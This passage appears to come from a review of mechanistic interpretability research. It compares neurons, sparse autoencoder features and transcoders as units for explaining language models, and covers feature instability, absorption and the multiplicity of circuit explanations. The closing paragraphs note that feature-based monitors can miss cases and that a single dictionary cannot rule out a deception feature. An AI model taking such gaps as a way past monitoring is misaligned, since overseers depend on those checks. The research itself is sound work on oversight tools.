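The third method also relies on responses. Responses measured on the task itself were a fairly good guide to which groups of neurons matter in that task, though not to which individual neurons do. Short verbal labels based on a few excerpts of general text failed as a guide. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as it should have, and the groups that worked had hundreds of members. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects. The max example suggests caution about that conclusion, because single swaps would also fail if several neurons carried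 the same information.

### What "in isolation" rules out

Defenders of neuron-level explanation can accept nearly all of these results. In their view, the evidence counts against inferring a neuron's role from the inputs that activate it most, but not against measuring its effect inside the working network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) recommends both observing and manipulating units, and reports that this reveals which visual concepts a classifier relies on for each kind of scene. More recent tools such as *ADAG* describe what a neuron promotes as well as what activates it.

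This reply is sound, but it gives up some advantages of studying neurons through their responses. Labeling a neuron from its top examples takes little work, and the label applies to every input. The effect of removing a neuron holds for particular inputs and depends on what else is active. Testing for redundancy means removing neurons together, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. Researchers therefore have to narrow the search, usually by looking at responses. Lampinen and colleagues warn that interventions can then confirm the candidates without revealing what the search missed. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the others, so that one mechanism among several looks like the only one.

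How far Rabiza's claim is right depends on what viewing a unit "in isolation" means. If it means looking at the unit's responses but not at the rest of the network, the claim is right, but it applies equally to directions and SAE features.

The claim is too strong if "in isolation" means studying one neuron at a time inside the working network. Zhou and colleagues removed a single unit and found that the network depends on it to recognise bedrooms and youth hostels. Such experiments will miss neurons that have backups, and Huang and colleagues found nothing this way on the tasks they tried in GPT-2 XL. Rabiza's more cautious wording, that neurons "often" fall short, fits these results better.

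## How neurons, features and circuits compare on equal terms

A fair comparison of neurons and learned features uses the same task, number of units and scoring method for both. Researchers build circuits from either neurons or features and test which makes the better circuit, so circuits are not a separate competitor.

"Better" can mean several things. Units are *sparse* if a few of them account for a behaviour. They are *readable* if people can tell what each one does. They are *sufficient for an explanation* if knowing the units and their connections is enough to know how the network produces the behaviour. A circuit of 200 neurons that nobody can label is sparse but not readable, and a readable feature may play no part in the behaviour being explained.

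### Features take an early lead

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to build circuits from SAE features and from neurons in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The circuits were tested on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". The feature circuits reproduced most of the behaviour with fewer than 100 nodes, whereas the neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. Crowdworkers also rated the features as significantly easier to interpret.

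Features also did better than neurons in a practical test. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. When they removed the features most responsible for this, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 63%, compared with 42% when they removed neurons instead.

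The circuit comparison was not quite equal, however. The feature circuits could include error nodes, each of which holds everything an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place in the model. One error node can carry far more information than one neuron, and Marks and colleagues say the two cannot be fairly compared. The feature circuits also depended heavily on the error nodes for the residual stream.

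This study also used the word "neuron" unusually broadly, to mean any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinear function had acted on it. Many of these neurons were therefore in places where the architecture gives no reason to prefer the neuron axes to other directions.

### Measuring neurons in a different place

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than 100 times larger. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits and 40 new pairs to test them. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, as in "The parents" and "The parent". They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their average values. They then measured faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour the circuit produces alone,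 and completeness, which is how much remains without it.

Most of the gap between neurons and features disappeared when they measured neurons just after the nonlinear function instead of at the output of the MLP block. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the block multiplies it by the neuron's outgoing weights:

2 × (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4) = (0.6, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8)

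This whole contribution takes one node if the nodes are neurons, but four if they are coordinates of the block's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and each neuron can write to all of them. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, and the rest of the gap came from the method for ranking units. Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with its activation. Marks and colleagues had used *integrated gradients*, which moves an activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradients along the way. This takes several passes through the model and can give noisy results in deep networks.

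Arora and colleagues switched to *RelP*, a method that needs one pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor the step applied to the current input. For instance, if a function turns 2 into 1.76, RelP treats it as multiplying by 0.88.

RelP also corrects for the way Llama's neurons multiply two numbers. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, the usual calculation of value times slope credits each number with the whole product of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the credit, so each number gets 3 and the total is 6.

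When RelP was used to choose which units to keep, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron once for each word position where it matters. RelP also slightly helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not SAEs trained on the residual stream. Because RelP affects only the choice of units and the final test ran on the original model, part of the neurons' earlier disadvantage came from a poor search for the right ones. The SAE circuits were still allowed error nodes, so the comparison did not favour neurons in that respect.

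The researchers got similar results on two Gemma 2 models, and when they searched with single sentences instead of pairs. This is good evidence that MLP neurons are sparse units for subject–verb agreement, and it removes the main support for the claim that circuits built from neurons must be far larger than circuits built from features.

This result is weaker evidence that 200 neurons are enough for an explanation. The test replaced MLP neurons but left the attention blocks running. In "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to carry the information that "athlete" is singular past "managers" to the next verb, and only attention can move information between words. Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, to exceed 80% faithfulness.

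### A neuron circuit for state capitals

To see whether neurons could also be readable, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions modelled on the Dallas example from work on attribution graphs, each asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city, and gave them to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For Dallas, their method found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer. Using Transluce's published automatic descriptions, they picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

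These clusters match the groups of transcoder features that Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues knew about those groups when they sorted the neurons, which makes the match less striking. They got stronger evidence by multiplying each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but scaling the "state" cluster did not change it.

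One neuron, described as representing the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals, had a large effect by itself. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Earlier single-neuron swaps in GPT-2 XL had failed on every task.

The study shows that some neurons in a circuit are readable and do roughly what their descriptions suggest. But the researchers chose the 23 partly because they had meaningful descriptions, and left the other 234 out of their account. Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to cluster neurons and describe the clusters, which their later ADAG system is meant to provide.

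### Are transcoder features neurons in disguise?

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski followed up this work in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by asking what transcoders add to the neurons a model already has. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. They also counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because different inputs produce the strongest activation in each direction.

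At first these pruned layers reproduced Gemma 3 4B's predictions badly. With a trained linear correction for each layer, they reproduced the predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the original layers' outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions. The corrections also required some extra training, which reduces one of the practical advantages of neurons.

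Shabalin and Piotrowski then found that many transcoder features closely copy a single neuron, reading from and writing to nearly the same directions. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these copies made up 8.9% of one transcoder's dictionary but 63.8% of its feature activations. The copies were also the most reproducible features. When two transcoders with 128,000 features were trained from different random starting points, about 16,500 features appeared in both, and about 11,100 were copies of neurons.

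Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had seemed to find the opposite in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They reported that only 3.2% of a transcoder's features closely matched a neuron and that 66% matched none even loosely. But they set a stricter threshold, looked at the middle of a different model and counted each feature once, however often it was active. On average, features that copy a neuron are active more than ten times as often as other features, and they are common only in the later half of a model. The evidence for neurons as units is therefore weaker in early layers, where other researchers had found compound terms spread over several neurons.

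Transcoders can still make neurons easier to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer activate. Transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons each, and some respond only to red. Even the features that copy single neurons are active only about a third as often as the neurons, so they may pick out a narrower meaning.

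An automated test of readability gave a similar result. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the examples that activated each unit most strongly, but clearly worse when they sampled from the whole range of activations. A test that uses only the top examples is easy to pass, since in BERT even random directions had top examples with a common theme.

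### Benchmarks for probing and description

Ye and colleagues ran the SAEBench tests on neurons. The table gives two of the scores for a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probing score measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from a few selected units. The description score measures how well a short description predicts when a unit is active.

| Units | Probing | Description |
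|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.879 | 0.817 |
| All neurons | 0.876 | 0.751 |
| Only the ten most active neurons | 0.832 | 0.807 |
| Neurons with random, untrained weights | 0.837 | 0.656 |

SAE features narrowly came first on both. Their lead was larger on a test of separating two entangled properties, such as gender and profession, where they scored 0.219 and neurons scored 0.048, but Ye and colleagues found that score highly unstable. One of them also judged 50 units of each kind from a middle layer of a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, without knowing which kind each was. That person could interpret 14 neurons, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the 27 transcoder features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. One person's ratings are limited evidence, but they suggest that most SAE features in that layer are as hard to interpret as most neurons.

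The last row of the table shows that probing can mislead. Neurons with random weights, which have learned nothing, did slightly better than the ten most active trained neurons. A layer has thousands of units, so some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran into the same problem. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, the best single neuron did better than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models. They then tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase separated texts that contained it from texts that didn't almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But the texts that activated that neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. With one transcoder, the top texts did contain the phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, but with a transcoder of a different design on another model, they did for only 2.6%. A good probing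 score therefore doesn't show that a unit stands for the concept, and the neurons' lead on the 113 tasks may mean little.

Researchers who already know which concept they want to detect or steer may need neither kind of unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) introduced those 113 tasks and found that SAEs did no better on them than logistic regression, a simple method that uses labelled examples to learn one weight for each number in a vector. For steering, Ye and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which SAE features did worse than simple methods based on the model's activations. These results are reasons not to train a dictionary just for a known concept. They don't favour neurons over directions, because the simple methods usually find directions that don't align with any single neuron.

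### Controls with random parts

If SAE features are units that the network uses, an SAE should do much better on a trained network than on a random one. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found apparently meaningful features in a transformer with random weights. Part of a feature's readability may therefore come from patterns in the text, which even a random network passes on, rather than from what the network has learned.

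*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network but made parts of the SAE random. One version fixed every dictionary direction at a random value and trained only the rest of the SAE. A looser version let each direction move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. Another fixed the encoder's directions at random values, so that chance largely determined which texts activated each entry.

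These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several standard measures. They scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

The strictest controls, which kept the dictionary directions completely fixed, did not match fully trained SAEs on every measure. One SAE design explained 58% of the variance with fixed directions and 85% when fully trained. Another scored about 0.6 on the editing test with fixed directions and above 0.7 when fully trained. The looser control also let directions change considerably, by up to 37 degrees. Training therefore does improve the directions, but some of the usual scores barely reflect the improvement.

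Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It undermines the inference that readable features are therefore the network's own units. Neurons avoid part of this problem because they are already in the network.

### Training networks to have better units

All these comparisons use networks that developers trained only to perform well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers also tried to make the units readable through training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. Sparse weights should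 also make the residual stream's axes less arbitrary, since rotating the axes would make most of the zeros nonzero.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given level of performance. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. They measured size by counting connections, which favors models with few connections. They also call size only a proxy for how interpretable a circuit is.

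Looking inside the circuits gives better evidence. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model produces.

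Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to recognise long nested lists, and it did. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake.

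This result is the best evidence in this comparison that neurons and other single coordinates can be enough for an explanation, because understanding the circuit let people predict a new error. It also means that whether neurons make good units depends partly on how developers train the network.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* concludes that training interpretable frontier models this way will be infeasible. Even in the small models, circuits for harder tasks include concepts spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

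The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

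## Whether there is one correct way to divide a network

Critics of using neurons as units of explanation often assume that a network has true units and that a better method will find them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such units *canonical*. A canonical set is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). People must also be able to understand each unit on its own, which rules out single weights.

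### Larger dictionaries add features and combine them

Leask and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then reconstructed the layer's activations. If the error fell, the new feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, but if it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now included it twice.

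Small dictionaries are incomplete, because larger ones contain many features that they lack. For example, the SAE with 1,536 entries had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on text where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differed less, at 2.52 and 2.23.

Large dictionaries have the opposite fault, because the sparsity penalty favours entries that combine simpler ones. Suppose a layer represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square is at (1, 1). An entry for each property would reconstruct this point with values of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single "blue square" entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a value of only 1.41. Both reconstruct the point exactly, so training favours the combined entry if the dictionary has room for it. With three colours and three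 shapes, an SAE could replace six simple entries with nine combined ones.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something that these parts miss.

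Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their evidence counts more against SAEs than against the existence of true units, because the blue square example is a problem only if "blue" and "square" are the real features and the SAE has missed them.

### A feature that fails on "short"

When a dictionary grows, one general feature often becomes several specific ones. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "starts with L" feature that splits into one for capital L and one for lower case. This does little harm, since both features are easy to recognise.

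They also describe a more troublesome fault, *feature absorption*. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most words beginning with S. Someone looking at its examples would label it "starts with S". But it was not active on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. Instead, a feature for the word "short" in its various forms was active.

Chanin and colleagues separately estimated the "starts with S" direction by training a simple classifier on labelled words. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in that direction, about a fifth as much as the main S feature. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's running vector. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After they took the S component out of the feature, removing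 the rest of it had no significant effect.

The cause is the same as with the blue square. The word "short" always begins with S, so using one entry for both facts incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's entry for the more general feature failed to activate when the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

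*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction cannot separate them without further assumptions. The S case is less extreme, because most words that begin with S are not "short", and a classifier with labelled examples did better than any SAE feature. Absorption is therefore not an argument against the existence of true units. If anything, it suggests that there was something definite that the SAE failed to capture correctly.

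### Changing only the random seed

The disagreement between SAEs that differ only in their random starting values is harder to explain away. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 entries each on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the entries so that the two dictionaries agreed as closely as possible.

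Paulo and Belrose measured agreement by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Each SAE entry has one direction for detecting a feature and another for rebuilding the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same entry in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did in a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B.

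Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Features that recurred more often were easier to describe on average, but a single training run still misses many features that people could understand.

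How much dictionaries from different runs agree depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with longer training, smaller dictionaries and older SAE designs that penalise activity. The newer TopK design was less stable. This is puzzling because TopK recovered nearly all the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, and two dictionaries that both did so would have to agree. One explanation is that a real layer has more features than the dictionary has entries, so each run picks a different selection. Larger dictionaries should then agree more, but in these experiments they agreed less. Real activations may not be sums of separate directions in the way the artificial data were.

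The disagreement looks less serious in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because they used a different model, dictionaries half the size and a looser test for a match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

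Deleting the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together those from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, divided along different directions. Two regions of this size would overlap a good deal anyway, because each takes up roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions.

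### Making dictionaries agree

Several groups have tried to make SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, and its features were more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the inner product of each entry's detecting and rebuilding directions to be 1. This made dictionaries from different seeds more alike and left almost no entries permanently inactive. Another approach, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), is to restrict the SAE's weights.

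Stability can be misleading, however. Two runs with the same seed will agree perfectly, but their agreement is not evidence about the network. Brzozowski and Chung argue that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, seemed stable because its runs shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for all its published Gemma SAEs, which may explain why other researchers found matching features across layers. Wimsatt warned about this kind of false robustness. When a constraint makes dictionaries agree, their agreement is evidence about the network only if there is independent reason to think that the network obeys the constraint.

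### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Circuits and algorithms raise the same problem, and researchers have counted the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit.

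They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they asked which logic gate each neuron could stand for. They counted an assignment of gates as an interpretation if it fitted the neurons' activations and was consistent from one layer to the next. The circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

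An invented example shows how one neuron can fit several gates. Suppose the first two neurons compute 2a + b and a + 2b:

| Inputs a, b | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two different descriptions of the network fit all four rows. If we treat the first neuron as "on" from 1 upwards and the second as "on" only at 3, they compute "a or b" and "a and b", and the later layers compute "or, but not and", which is XOR. If we set both thresholds at 2, the first neuron is on exactly when a is true and the second exactly when b is true, so the later layers do the whole XOR computation.

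Interventions can rule out some explanations of this kind, so Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could serve as each algorithm's variables. They counted a match only if swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. After excluding matches already covered by a broader one, they found 159, including some for each algorithm.

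As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, though the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

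These totals overstate the problem. The circuit test does not check for completeness, so it counts each copy of a duplicated mechanism as a separate explanation. It also counts circuits separately when they differ by only one unimportant connection. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test based on interventions.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The intervention test also has a weakness, because its result depends on which maps we allow between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues allowed only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

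The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activation in every layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the map can work as a lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the inputs involved in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The match then provides no information about how the network computes its answers, because the map itself is carrying out the algorithm.

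The second assumption is essential. It fails for the earlier network that adds a, b and c, so no map, however complex, could find b + c there. This limit does not apply to a layer that keeps all the information about its input. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all of that information.

Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to choose the right name, as in the GPT-2 small circuit, and the algorithm's one variable was the order of the names. A complex map matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When the map was a rotation, the match for a model of 410 million parameters improved roughly as the model did during training and came close to perfect only at the end.

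Restricting the map to rotations makes the test informative again, because it can now fail. A rotation has to treat all inputs alike and cannot store a separate answer for each, so most wrong algorithms will not fit. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. If it does not, a rotation may miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to read the Pythia result as support for linear encoding, but say they cannot justify this formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

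Testing a map on new cases helps too. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map with one set of names and tested it with another, it did badly. A lookup table has no entries for new names, whereas a real mechanism for tracking word order should work with any name the model can handle.

### Constraints, pluralism and tools

One response is to look for stronger constraints, so that only one answer fits the evidence. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which their data determine the units, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. They cite a type of SAE that learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers the concepts that vary between them. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the SAE cannot separate the two. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can be told apart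 with a magnet but not by look or weight.

Simplicity alone is probably not enough to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one, and they ask why a completely different account should be rejected for having one more node. They suggest requiring a justification for whatever parts an explanation leaves out. The case for this approach would be much stronger if methods with different assumptions, started from different seeds, found the same units in a large model. So far the clearest successes are in toy networks whose mechanisms researchers already know.

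Others doubt that there is a single answer. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct. This supports the pluralist view of units, but it is a weak answer to Méloux and colleagues, who held the question and the level fixed and still found competing algorithms for the same network that give different accounts of its intermediate steps.

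Rival ways of dividing a network would be equally good if they made the same predictions about every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Among the results on networks, the unstable features that share a region are the closest example. If researchers could translate each dictionary into the others without loss, the choice among them would be a matter of convention, like the direction of a map's grid.

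Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, take the more practical view that a dictionary is a tool to be chosen for the task. Williams and colleagues also judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This view gains support when the best choice varies by task, as the best SAE design does in SAEBench. It would lose support if one division kept performing best on tasks it was not designed for, because that success would need an explanation. Joshi and colleagues object that a tool can work well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere, and that nobody can predict when it will fail without knowing why it worked.

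### Does it matter if the explanation already works?

If an explanation already lets people predict and control a network, an equally successful rival does no harm as long as the two agree about everything people plan to do. Some conclusions also survive a change of units. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics. Dictionaries from different seeds had little in common, with an average similarity of about 0.35, but the measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained networks.

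Rival explanations cause problems where they disagree. An engineer who knows of one circuit for an unwanted behaviour might remove it and find that a second circuit still produces the behaviour. Someone who uses a feature to monitor a network might find that it fails to activate in some cases, like the S feature that missed "short". In both cases, the explanation had predicted well before it failed when it mattered.

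Differences between seeds most weaken claims that a model lacks a feature. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so establish, for example, that it will never lie. A single dictionary cannot support that, because another seed would have found thousands of different features, many of them easy to understand. If no feature for deception turns up, the model may have none, or the dictionary may have missed one that another seed would have found. Training a few more dictionaries would make a miss less likely, but Paulo and Belrose were still finding new features with nine.
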